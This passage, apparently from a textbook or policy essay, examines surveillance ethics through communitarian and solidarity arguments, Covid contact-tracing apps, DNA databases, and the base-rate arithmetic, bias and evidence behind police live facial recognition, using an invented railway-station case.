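In *A Liberal Communitarian Conception of Privacy*, the American sociologist Amitai Etzioni (2012) makes a bolder case for giving up privacy. Communitarians hold that communities shape people and that people have obligations to their communities. Etzioni calls his version liberal because it gives individual rights and the common good equal standing at the start. The right balance between them then changes with circumstances.

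He argues that a community needs to see what its members do. People mostly behave well because neighbours would notice if they didn't, and the less neighbours can see, the more work is left for the police. His example is a swimming pool containing a chemical that makes a blue cloud around anyone who urinates. He thinks this would discourage people from urinating in the pool without law enforcement, though he admits no study has tested it. He applies the same reasoning to domestic violence. If neighbours felt free to ask about bruises, they might stop the abuse before anyone had enough evidence for a warrant.

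If Etzioni is right, protecting people's privacy from one another leads to more state surveillance. But surveillance by the state and surveillance by neighbours can also grow together. *The new lateral surveillance and a culture of suspicion* (2008) examines anti-terrorism campaigns in which governments urged citizens to watch one another on the state's behalf and report suspicious people.

Etzioni would let governments limit privacy only after considering four things. They need strong evidence of a serious threat to the common good. They should first try measures that don't limit privacy. If those fail, they should choose the least intrusive measure that works. For example, an employer testing bus drivers for drugs can check that a urine sample is warm instead of watching the driver produce it. Finally, governments should reduce the side effects of the measure they choose. Health workers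 tracing an infection can warn people that they have been exposed without telling them who was infected.

These conditions can also favour privacy. Etzioni's book *The Limits of Privacy* covers HIV tests for newborn babies, identity cards and medical records. A review in Salon (1999) noted that he wanted stronger protection for medical records because he thought companies were exploiting them with no important benefit to the public.

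A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Etzioni's approach to privacy "rootless". The criticism is fair in one respect, because the four conditions don't specify how serious a threat must be to justify a given intrusion. Etzioni's remarks about SARS, a lethal virus that spread in 2003, show the difficulty. In a passage the Cato writer quotes, he approves of making contagious people stay at home, since the benefit was high and the intrusion limited. In 2012 he listed SARS among the fears that had proved too small to justify new limits on privacy. Both judgements may be correct, but he made the second with hindsight, whereas officials have to decide during the outbreak.

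Under Etzioni's conditions, the board should first try lights and guards at the station, then a short watchlist, then some protection for the lookalike. The conditions don't settle whether the board may scan the commuter if the assaults continue despite these measures.

### Can anyone compel solidarity?

Liberals object to turning solidarity into law. If a woman hands over her data to avoid a fine, she has shown only that she wants to avoid the fine. The state has coerced her, and calling the result solidarity makes the coercion sound like her own choice. On the liberal view that Prainsack and Buyx describe, nobody, including the state, can claim solidarity from another person, who must either feel it already or be persuaded.

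They contrast this with a "relational" view, on which people's interests and identities grow out of their ties to others. On this view, solidarity comes before individual rights and matters at least as much. The state still does not have unlimited authority, because neither the community's interest nor the individual's outweighs the other in advance. Prainsack and Buyx consider their definition compatible with both views.

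Some theorists go further than the liberals and say that help is never solidarity if the recipient has a right to it. That would rule out tax-funded hospitals, which many people regard as the best example of solidarity. Prainsack and Buyx reply that an act can be both legally required and an act of solidarity. A citizen may vote for a health tax and pay it willingly, and the law assures her that everyone else will pay too.

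This reply works for people who would contribute if they were sure that others would. The law still coerces anyone who would refuse regardless, even if her neighbours support it. Coercion can be justified, as when a doctor confines a patient with a deadly infection, but only by the harm it prevents.

Chadwick and Berg also disagree with Prainsack and Buyx about whether people have a moral duty to take part in research. Chadwick and Berg derive this duty from solidarity. Prainsack and Buyx deny that people have any duty, legal or moral, to take part merely because research benefits the public. They would have officials explain the benefits and ask people to take part.

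Compulsion also comes in degrees. The commuter can avoid the cameras by taking the stairs at the station's side entrance, but a passenger in a wheelchair cannot. The board would need to add a ramp there before it could say that people walk past the cameras willingly.

### Contact tracing during Covid-19

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently met, so that they can isolate before they infect others. In 2020 many governments introduced phone apps to speed it up. Phones with the app exchange random numbers by Bluetooth whenever they are close together, and each phone keeps a list of the numbers it has received. In a **decentralised** system, that list stays on the phone. When a user tests positive, her phone releases the numbers it has sent, other phones check their lists for them, and no official learns who met whom. In a **centralised** system, a user who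 tests positive sends her list to the health authority, which works out whom to warn.

South Korea collected far more data. According to the philosopher Tom Sorell in *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency* (edited by Macnish and Henschke, 2023), officials traced infected people through card payments, security cameras and mobile phone masts, and texted people who had been nearby. New cases peaked at 990 on 29 February 2020 and fell to 47 on 6 April, without the lockdowns that many other countries imposed.

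Sorell thinks this record justifies the tracking. He argues that privacy matters because it lets people run their lives by their own choices. They can't do that if they are dead or gravely ill, so in an emergency saving lives takes priority over privacy. He thinks the designers of Britain's app overvalued privacy. Its users could decline to report symptoms or to share their contacts, and each of these choices could cause delay.

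Like the argument that no right is worth much without security, this doesn't show how much privacy a given reduction in risk is worth. It's also hard to tell from the Korean figures how much the tracking contributed to the fall in cases, because South Korea was also testing people quickly and on a large scale. Some of the texts revealed intimate details, including visits to "love hotels". Sorell agrees that this was wrong and warns that such messages could have led to stigma or even retaliation. They also count against Etzioni's view that communities in liberal democracies can safely watch their members because the penalties they impose are usually light.

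The British evidence is more favourable to the app than one would expect from Sorell's criticism. The app for England and Wales was voluntary and decentralised. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that its contact tracing prevented about a million infections in its first year, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million, and about 9,600 deaths. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* reports an earlier estimate by Wymant and colleagues of 100,000 to 900,000 infections prevented. The ranges are wide because researchers had to model how the epidemic would have developed without the app.

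*Identifying Barriers to the Adoption of Digital Contact Tracing Apps in England* notes that officials justified spending £76 million on developing the app by saying it would avert another lockdown, but two more followed. The app still probably saved thousands of lives, without any official knowing who had met whom.

### Does everyone have a duty to join?

In another chapter of the same book, Seumas Miller and Marcus Smith argue that fighting the pandemic was a collective responsibility, meaning one that people have to fulfil together, each doing their part in the belief that others will do theirs. Each person therefore had a moral duty to download an effective app, but only if enough others did, because joining would otherwise be pointless.

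Miller and Smith's argument doesn't depend on people feeling alike, so it avoids the weakness in Prainsack and Buyx's account. A healthy student may see nothing in common with a retired teacher, but teachers like her taught him to read, and the café where he works may need customers her age. Miller and Smith call this a "web of interdependence" and think it creates obligations in both directions. The nurse could make the same argument to the commuter, who may one day need a night-shift nurse.

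It is less clear how much such a debt covers. The commuter might repay it through her taxes, and Miller and Smith accept that the obligation has limits when the burden on the helper is disproportionate. They think the burden of using an app was small enough. If too few people volunteered, in their view, the state might be justified in compelling the rest, because the lives at stake outweighed everyone's freedom to refuse.

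This last step assumes that an app needs a certain number of users before it does much good. Early estimates put the figure at about 60 per cent of the population. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* reports that 56 per cent of smartphone owners aged 16 or over had downloaded the British app by the end of 2020, and only 28 per cent of people had actively used it. Yet Wymant and colleagues estimated that every 1 per cent increase in downloads reduced infections by 0.8 to 2.3 per cent.

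If so, each extra user helped, even when most people didn't use the app. That strengthens the individual's moral duty to use it, since other people's failure to join is no excuse, but weakens the case for compulsion, since a voluntary app can help a good deal without reaching 60 per cent. Compulsion could still have saved more lives, unless it drove people to leave their phones at home.

China made its Health Code app compulsory. The app gave each user a green, yellow or red rating, which people had to show to use public transport or enter a shopping centre. Miller and Smith report that the authorities didn't explain how the system chose the colours, and that the app sent people's locations to the police. They doubt that citizens of liberal democracies would accept this. Norway suspended its app, which collected location data as well as Bluetooth contacts, after the national data protection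 agency criticised it.

### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. People could choose whether to install it, and the government assured them it would use the data only for contact tracing. The system was centralised. A phone stored its contacts in encrypted form, and the health ministry could decode them once the user uploaded them.

In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also use their ordinary legal powers to obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. By then nearly four in five residents were using the app or a small token that did the same job. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

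The government had a case, because a murder victim's family also has a claim on other people's help, and it would be strange for the police to ignore a record that could identify the killer. But residents had agreed to carry the app because they all faced the same infection, not to help with murder inquiries. Many might have agreed to that too if the government had asked, as Prainsack and Buyx would recommend. Opening the data to murder inquiries was **function creep**, the use of data for purposes beyond the one that justified collecting it, and it turned an act of solidarity into something the participants hadn't chosen.

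The episode also bears on Sorell's case for central storage. He argues that people can have privacy without controlling their own data if a reliable custodian controls it for them, and he stresses how different health bodies are from security services. In Singapore, that difference depended on a promise that existing law overrode. A decentralised app that stores only random numbers gives the police much less to ask for, whatever ministers later decide.

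It is harder to say whether the disclosure reduced people's willingness to help. In May 2021 the government began requiring the app or token for entry to many public places, so later usage figures are a very weak measure of trust.

### Everyone's DNA

A DNA profile is a list of numbers that describes a person's DNA at a few chosen points. It can distinguish almost any two people, except identical twins. Police compare profiles from crime scenes with those on file. In 2007, police in England and Wales could take and keep the DNA of anyone they arrested for anything more than a minor offence, even if they never charged the person. The database therefore reflected whom the police chose to arrest, and black people were heavily overrepresented in it.

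The New Atlantis' *Liberty, Privacy, and DNA Databases* describes a hypothetical man in the suburbs of Richmond, Virginia, who happens to look like a burglar. A witness wrongly identifies him, and the police arrest him. They catch the real burglar the next day and release the man, but his DNA stays on file. The lookalike at the station could end up in the same position after one false alert.

In 2007 Stephen Sedley, then a judge of the Court of Appeal in London, called the existing arrangement indefensible and suggested putting everyone in the country on the database, including visitors. Innocent people who had once been arrested would then be no easier to trace than anyone else, and the police could identify offenders they had never encountered before.

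This is perhaps the clearest case for compulsory solidarity in policing. Everyone would bear a small burden that would otherwise fall only on people who were unlucky or whom the police disliked. It also addresses Waldron's worry that majorities approve of security measures that restrict only other people. Members of parliament whose own children were on the database would have a reason to insist on strict rules for its use.

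But putting everyone in the database wouldn't spread the burden equally, because officers would still decide which crimes to investigate and where to look for traces. If they concentrated on poor districts, the matches would mostly lead to people who lived there. The database would also draw more innocent people into investigations, since anyone who had dropped a coffee cup near a robbery might have to explain it. And nobody could refuse to be included, just as Dutch citizens couldn't get a passport without registering their biometrics.

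The duty to contribute also seems weaker here than during the pandemic. Few people faced an imminent threat that their own profile would help remove, and most would have to give a new sample, which is a greater demand than sharing an existing record. In 2015, after a suicide bombing at a mosque, Kuwait passed a law requiring everyone to provide DNA, but its constitutional court struck the law down two years later.

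A simpler way to treat innocent people alike is to delete the profiles of everyone without a conviction. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's indefinite retention of such profiles. Sedley's complaint about unfairness supports deletion just as well as it supports a universal database. The choice between them depends on how many serious crimes the extra profiles would help solve, and on whether people would willingly give their DNA for that purpose.

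### Solidarity with the people under watch

In *Surveillance after September 11* (2003), the sociologist David Lyon comes close to reversing the argument that solidarity is a reason to accept surveillance. He argues that the new systems sort people into categories and treat them differently, most obviously through racial profiling, and that more intensive surveillance could undermine social trust and democratic participation. People who suspect each other are less likely to make sacrifices for each other, so a measure that relies on solidarity might gradually weaken it.

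*The New Culture of Security and Surveillance*, a chapter by a member of the European Group on Ethics, explains how this might happen. Most people who go through airport security assume that they belong to the good "we" and that the search is aimed at others. They put up with it, and with the harsher treatment of people who seem to be "others". But nobody tells them the criteria, so they can't be sure which group they are in. They start to watch their own behaviour and to look at strangers with suspicion.

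Neither work measures trust before and after a surveillance system is installed, so the process they describe is plausible but unproven. Cameras might instead lead the nurse to trust strangers more, if they made her less afraid of the men on the platform. Most likely, trust rises among passengers whom the police never stop and falls among those they stop repeatedly. An average for the whole station would then hide both changes.

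Others use the word solidarity to organise resistance. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, want to bring together workers whose employers monitor them and people who have been in prison or on parole. Their findings are preliminary, but they give examples of technology that affects both groups. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in shops in mostly black and poor neighbourhoods, both to deter crime and to watch staff. Some parole authorities have used Veriato, a program that companies bought to measure their employees' productivity. McErlean and colleagues acknowledge that workers, unlike prisoners, can leave, and they expect opposition from people who think that prisoners deserve to be watched.

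This use of the word fits Prainsack and Buyx's definition as well as the nurse's does. A warehouse worker who campaigns for parolees because the same software tracks her and them accepts a burden to help people whose position she recognises as like her own. Opposing sides can even appeal to solidarity over the same measure, as supporters and opponents of letting insurers use genetic information did in the 1990s.

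What solidarity requires therefore depends largely on who counts as "us". Suppose the police chief tells the board that passengers should stand together against violent criminals. His "us" is everyone who has nothing to fear from the watchlist. The lookalike has committed no crime and ought to belong, but the software keeps excluding him by matching him to someone on the watchlist. If "us" means everyone who uses the station, he has the same claim on the commuter as the nurse has. A man whom a court has banned from the building but who still needs to catch a train has that claim too, to some extent.

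*The New Culture of Security and Surveillance* suggests thinking of other people as neighbours, who are neither friends nor enemies and haven't chosen each other, but have to share the same place. That describes railway passengers well. On this view, the board may use cameras against someone who attacks a neighbour, but it must also count the lookalike among the people it is protecting.

The board could test an appeal to solidarity by asking what the people making it would give up. If passengers want the lookalike to put up with being stopped for their safety, they should be ready to do something for him, such as accept the extra risk of a higher threshold or contribute to a fund for people harmed by the use of data. If they refuse, he has good reason to think they are only using him.

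## Estimating what a measure gains, what it costs and who pays

Whether the commuter owes the nurse her cooperation depends partly on how much that cooperation would help. With live facial recognition, the benefit depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras, which the police seldom know in advance.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose the cameras at the invented station scan 100,000 faces, and 50 belong to people on the watchlist. The system recognises 80 per cent of those 50 and wrongly reports a match for one in 10,000 of the other people. It gives 40 correct alerts and about ten false ones, so about 20 per cent of the alerts are wrong.

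Now suppose that only five listed people come through. The same software gives four correct alerts and still gives about ten false ones, because the innocent crowd is almost as large as before. Ten of the 14 alerts, or 71 per cent, are now wrong, so an officer who acts on every alert will mostly stop innocent people.

In both cases the supplier could truthfully say that the system is right about 99.99 per cent of innocent passengers. A passenger can use that figure to judge her risk of being wrongly flagged, but an officer can't use it to decide how far to trust an alert. The problem is worse when the targets are terrorists. With the same error rates, a programme that searched 60 million people's records for 100 plotters would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 6,000 other people.

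False alerts also depend on the length of the watchlist, and the National Physical Laboratory expects them to rise in proportion to it. At a threshold of 55, it expects one false alert for every 5,700 innocent passers-by if the list holds 18,000 photographs, and one for every 57,000 if it holds 1,800. For 100,000 passengers, that means about 18 false alerts with the longer list and about two with the shorter one.

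Percentages can mislead readers who forget how few people in a crowd are wanted. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes advice from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, on lowering the force's threshold from 55 to 51. He said this would bring 1.7 per cent more identifications and 0.23 per cent more false alerts, and thought the change was not necessarily worth making. The first figure is a percentage of wanted people and the second is a percentage of everybody else, so with 50 wanted people in a crowd of 100,000, the police would find about one more of them and get about 230 more false alerts.

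However, the 0.23 per cent appears to come from the laboratory's test with 180,000 photographs. Essex's watchlists hold roughly 2,000, which would reduce the extra false alerts to two or three. That would make it much harder to decide whether finding one more wanted person justifies the extra mistakes.

### Police figures from London and Essex

London's Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people after using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. In that period the system falsely alerted on ten people, four of whom officers did not stop, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch (2025) put the number of people scanned that year at more than three million, which means about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, a far lower rate than in the invented case. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about one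 alert in a hundred was wrong.

The force's later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests in total, and 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year.

In 18 deployments during a London railway trial between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces and got one alert, which was false (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). The trial therefore had one of the lowest error rates of any deployment per face scanned, but the highest possible error rate per alert.

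| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented station, 50 listed people | 100,000 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Invented station, 5 listed people | 100,000 | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| Essex, 16 deployments | 281,344 | 145 | 0 | 0% |
| London railway trial | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The Essex row adds up the deployments that Essex Police list on their website. At that rate, the railway trial would have produced about 250 correct alerts. Perhaps few of the wanted people use those stations, or they read the published dates and stayed away, or the software missed them. Nobody can tell from the police figures, because the software keeps no record of the people it fails to recognise.

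Counting misses requires sending known people past the cameras. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, Essex, during real deployments. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory later found 89 per cent with the same manufacturer's software and the same threshold. The board should plan on a rate closer to the field result. If the cameras found half of the 50 listed people instead of 80 per cent, there would be 25 correct alerts alongside the ten false alerts.

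Big Brother Watch disputes that the people flagged in London were mainly serious offenders. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, and that more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people arrested up to then had been charged or cautioned. Both descriptions can be true. In the Essex deployments, officers approached people after 118 of the 145 alerts and made 44 arrests. A watchlist may include missing people and people under court orders as well as suspected rapists, so the board would need the results broken down by why each person was listed.

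Outsiders can't always check the figures. The Metropolitan Police tried cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. About 470,000 people walked past, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the force reported one false alert. Statewatch objected in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had published these results without the full evaluation.

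### Why arrests don't measure crime prevented

The Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that those arrested included a man wanted for a rape in Croydon the previous November and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, in a case that began with an assault in 2004. Both arrests may have served justice, but the first probably did far more to protect the public.

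To estimate from arrests how many crimes were prevented, one has to know whether the police would have found each person anyway and, if not, what that person would have done. One also has to subtract whatever the officers would otherwise have achieved, for example by patrolling the platforms instead of waiting beside a camera van.

A fall in crime doesn't by itself show how much a surveillance measure helped. London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record. The head of the Metropolitan Police gave part of the credit to facial recognition and part to detective work and action against organised crime, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Without a similar city that lacked the cameras for comparison, nobody can say how much each contributed.

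Attempts to measure an effect on crime have found little so far. Cardiff University researchers evaluated South Wales Police's 69 trials between 2017 and 2020 and could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly. The Cambridge researchers also examined crime levels in Essex and found no noticeable effect during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Short deployments that move from town to town would be unlikely to have a visible effect even if they worked, so these findings are weak evidence that permanent cameras at one station would fail.

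To test the cameras, researchers could install them at some stations and not at others, preferably choosing at random from a group with similar problems. The stations without cameras should get the same number of extra officers as those with them, since the officers alone may deter robbers. Researchers would then compare robberies and assaults before and after at both groups of stations, and count crime in the surrounding streets in case the robbers had only moved there.

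A test at one station is probably too small to show whether the cameras prevent robberies. Suppose the station has 48 robberies in six months and the cameras would prevent a quarter of them. The police would expect 36 robberies in the next six months, but chance alone often makes two half-years differ by 12. The board could run the test jointly with other cities, run it for longer, or admit that it won't find out.

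### Evidence on ordinary cameras and bulk data

Researchers know much more about ordinary security cameras. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations, each comparing a place that got cameras with a similar place that didn't. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in the places with cameras relative to the others. The effect was strongest in car parks, and stronger where staff watched the screens. The review found no significant effect on violent crime.

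*The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) examines a case closer to the invented one, the Stockholm underground. Stations there got cameras at different times, which allowed a comparison between stations that had them and stations that did not yet. Crime fell by about a quarter at stations in the city centre. The cameras deterred planned crimes such as pickpocketing and robbery but not assault, and some of the crime moved to nearby areas. If the invented station followed the same pattern, cameras would reduce the robberies but do little about the sexual assaults. Face recognition might do better by leading officers to known attackers, but only if they were already on the watchlist.

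Nobody can run such a comparison for bulk data collection, which gathers records about whole populations, so officials have to go through past cases instead. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, did this in its 2014 *Report on the Telephone Records Program*, which covered the National Security Agency's collection of records of whom Americans called, when and for how long. With access to classified material, the board examined the cases that officials had presented as successes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found without it.

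Two of the five members thought the majority judged the programme too narrowly by counting foiled plots, since investigators could also use the records to reassure themselves quickly that a foreign plot had no American branch. This is a real benefit, but officials could claim it for almost any database, so they would need to show how often it saved time and whether a request to the phone companies would have been too slow.

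A British review of different powers was more favourable. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined some 60 cases for his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) and concluded that bulk interception was of vital use to the intelligence agencies. The two reviews don't contradict each other, because intercepting foreign communications differs from storing everyone's domestic phone records. Both had to rely on cases the agencies knew about and could document, and couldn't count the leads that analysts missed while following up useless ones.

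### Costs in money, stops and silence

Money is the easiest cost to estimate. The railway trial cost £320,786 in equipment hire and police staffing. If a station guard costs £40,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the same sum would pay for eight guards for a year.

The harm from false stops is harder to estimate. A stop may last a minute, or it may lead to a court case, as the mistaken stop of Shaun Thompson did. No arrest followed a false live alert in the Metropolitan Police's reporting year, but retrospective searches can also go wrong. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with someone else. An estimate should include the hours such people lose and the cost of correcting the mistake.

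A false alert may also harm someone who was never there. The National Physical Laboratory notes that if software mistakes a lookalike for a man on the watchlist, the system may log the man on the watchlist as present. Someone could later treat that entry as evidence that he broke a court order.

Early police evaluations mostly ignored such harms. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* summarises a study by Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li of ten London trials between 2016 and 2019. They found that the police focused on identifying and arresting wanted people and gave little attention to adverse effects.

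Surveillance can also have a **chilling effect**, where people avoid lawful acts because they are watched or think they are. Most measurements of this effect concern the internet, where researchers can use Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 as a natural experiment because millions of people suddenly learned how much the US government could see.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects for 32 months. After the disclosures, views immediately fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend became a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop. But the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Page views also don't show who stopped reading.

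*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) examined Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries. Independent raters had scored each search term by how much trouble or embarrassment it might cause. Searches for the most sensitive terms fell after the disclosures, including some about health. The drop in health searches is more troubling than Penney's result, because someone who doesn't look up a symptom may see a doctor too late. The study's main weakness is that the news reached every country at once, so there was no unaffected country for comparison.

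An experiment can avoid that problem. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Among those reminded, people who considered the monitoring justified became less willing to speak up when they thought most others disagreed with them. However, the sample was small, and the participants only said what they would do.

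Together, these studies make it likely that some people hold back when they think the state is watching. The board can't use them to estimate how many passengers would avoid a station with face recognition, because giving up a train journey is harder than skipping a web page. It could measure some of this avoidance directly by counting passengers at the main and side entrances on days with and without the cameras, including days with a demonstration in the city. The count would miss the commuter's objection if she resented the cameras but walked past them anyway, so that objection would still need to be stated in words.

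### Unequal errors

The newest British tests examined whether the software treats groups differently. In the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, only three volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Three people are too few to show whether there is a difference between groups.

The difference becomes clear at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with some 180,000 photographs on the list, Black women set off false alerts on 2.67 per cent of their walks and white volunteers on none. The laboratory then calculated the rates for a more realistic list of 18,000. National police guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than one person in 1,000. The software meets that standard on average, with one in 1,900, but the rate for Black women is about one in 375. A board that looked only at the average would approve a setting that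 doesn't meet the standard for Black women, who are the most likely to be stopped by mistake.

The Cambridge test produced six false matches. Four involved Black participants, who accounted for just under a quarter of the observations. The researchers called this finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Their caution is fair, because six is a small number and one person can cause several false matches.

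The tests also measured how often the software failed to recognise someone on the list. In the laboratory's test at 55, it recognised Black men on 94 per cent of their walks and white men on 86 per cent, a gap that could have been due to chance. In Chelmsford, it recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, and men more often than women. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates that an offender passing the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black.

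The victims of white offenders have a complaint too, since the system protects them less, even if a wanted man has no right to be overlooked. Essex Police paused their deployments after the Cambridge study and resumed them in April 2026 at the same threshold of 55, which they consider fair because the laboratory found no significant differences at that setting. The supplier has since reported 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. These figures are good evidence that false alerts are rare in Essex, but they don't show whom the cameras miss.

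In real use, unequal results can also come from where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. Eight of the ten people falsely alerted on in London in 2024–25 were Black. Computer Weekly reports that, according to research led by the London politician Zoë Garbett, more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with larger than average Black populations, including Thornton Heath, where the population is 40 per cent Black. If 40 per cent of all the people scanned had been Black and everyone had run the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would have been about 1 in 80. Location alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The make-up of the watchlist might explain it, since a Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly matched if the list contains many Black faces. Nobody could check this in Essex, because the police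 there do not routinely record the ethnicity of people on their lists.

### Who is behind the average

Errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test at threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from three volunteers. Roughly one in four of their walks triggered a false alert, while no one else's did, so the average rate of 0.17 per cent does not describe either group.

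The lookalike at the invented station may be in this position. If he commutes on 20 days a month and resembles a listed man as closely as those volunteers did, he could set off about five alerts a month. A shorter watchlist helps him only if it leaves out the man he resembles. The board could ask the police to count how many different people set off false alerts, as well as the number of alerts. It could also ask them to give officers a way to recognise him without keeping his face in another database.

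An average can also hide who benefits. Suppose the cameras prevent 12 robberies in six months, ten of them after nine in the evening. If 2,000 regular passengers travel after nine and 48,000 travel during the day, the cameras spare one in 200 of the evening passengers a robbery, but only one in 24,000 of the daytime passengers. If the robbers move to a tram stop down the road, some people who never use the station will be robbed instead, and the station's statistics will not include those robberies.

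### Signs of a poor estimate

A board member doesn't need to be a statistician to notice that an estimate is weak. Several faults appear again and again:

- It has no baseline. A police force reports arrests or a fall in crime without estimating what would have happened without the cameras.
- It considers no alternative. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) on new rules for police biometrics compared only two courses, keeping the existing law or creating a new framework. It was a preliminary document, and a fuller assessment is due to follow, but a final decision would need more options than that. For the station, they should include guards and lighting.
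- It counts benefits for a whole city or country and costs for one person. The Metropolitan Police speak of removing thousands of offenders from London's streets, while Essex Police assure the individual that the software disregards her in under a second. Both claims may be right, but nobody can weigh one against the other.
- It gives an error rate without the conditions. The Essex Police website equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The two figures seem to come from watchlists of very different lengths.
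- It treats a small trial without errors as proof of accuracy. A trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. Even if the true rate were one in 5,000, a trial of that size would show no false alerts more than one time in five.
- It leaves the meaning of success until the results are in. By June 2026 the railway trial had scanned over 330,000 faces without one correct alert, as Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) records. In August the force nevertheless extended the trial until November to see how the system performed on the Underground, as Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports. There may have been good reasons to continue. But Fraser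 Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, had a simple standard for a system meant to catch people: "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught."

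## Finding out what the public accepts

The police board couldn't work out from even a perfect estimate how many innocent people passengers would let the police stop to catch one robber. The board could ask passengers, but the answer depends a good deal on the method. An opinion survey gets quick answers from many people. In a choice experiment, people pick between described options, and researchers infer from their choices what mattered to them. At a deliberative event, a smaller group learns about the subject and discusses it before giving a view.

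The European Union helped pay for a large project of each kind. All three collected their answers in 2013 and 2014, soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures, which may have made people warier of surveillance than usual.

### What people say they value

The PRISMS survey project interviewed about 27,000 people across the European Union to find out whether those who value security more value privacy less. Its questions avoided the words "privacy" and "security" because those words might suggest that people had to choose between the two. *Privacy and Security Perceptions of European Citizens* reports that both mattered to people and that there was no significant correlation between how much they valued each.

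This is good evidence that the public doesn't divide into people who want privacy and people who want security. But it doesn't refute the trade-off that Posner and Vermeule describe, which concerns what a government can provide rather than what people want. People can want two things and still have to choose between them, as many home buyers do with a short commute and a large garden.

PRISMS also gave people eight short stories about surveillance, described in *Surveillance, Privacy and Security* (Friedewald, Burgess and colleagues, 2017). The stories varied in whether a public body or a company did the watching, and whether it took place online or in the street. Respondents said whether they agreed with what was happening and whether they thought it affected fundamental rights. Some stories came with milder alternatives, which is useful because a person who rejects one measure may accept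 a gentler version of it.

The hypothetical board would learn more from a British survey. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports an online survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, carried out in January 2025. Researchers invited a random sample from a standing panel, and 40 per cent of those invited took part. Overall, 64 per cent supported police use of the technology and 11 per cent opposed it. POST, the British Parliament's research office, notes that independent studies found similar results.

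Other questions in the same survey produced very different figures:

| What people said about police use of facial recognition | Share |
|---|---|
| Live scanning for suspects is at least sometimes acceptable | 88% |
| Live scanning is acceptable at train and bus stations | 70% |
| They support police use in general | 64% |
| Live scanning for suspects is always or usually acceptable | 59% |
| Live scanning is acceptable in residential streets | 37% |
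| Live scanning for suspects is always acceptable | 24% |
| Police use makes them feel personally safer | 23% |

A minister could accurately announce that 88 per cent of the public accept live facial recognition, while a campaigner could use answers to the same question to show, just as accurately, that only 24 per cent accept it without reservation.

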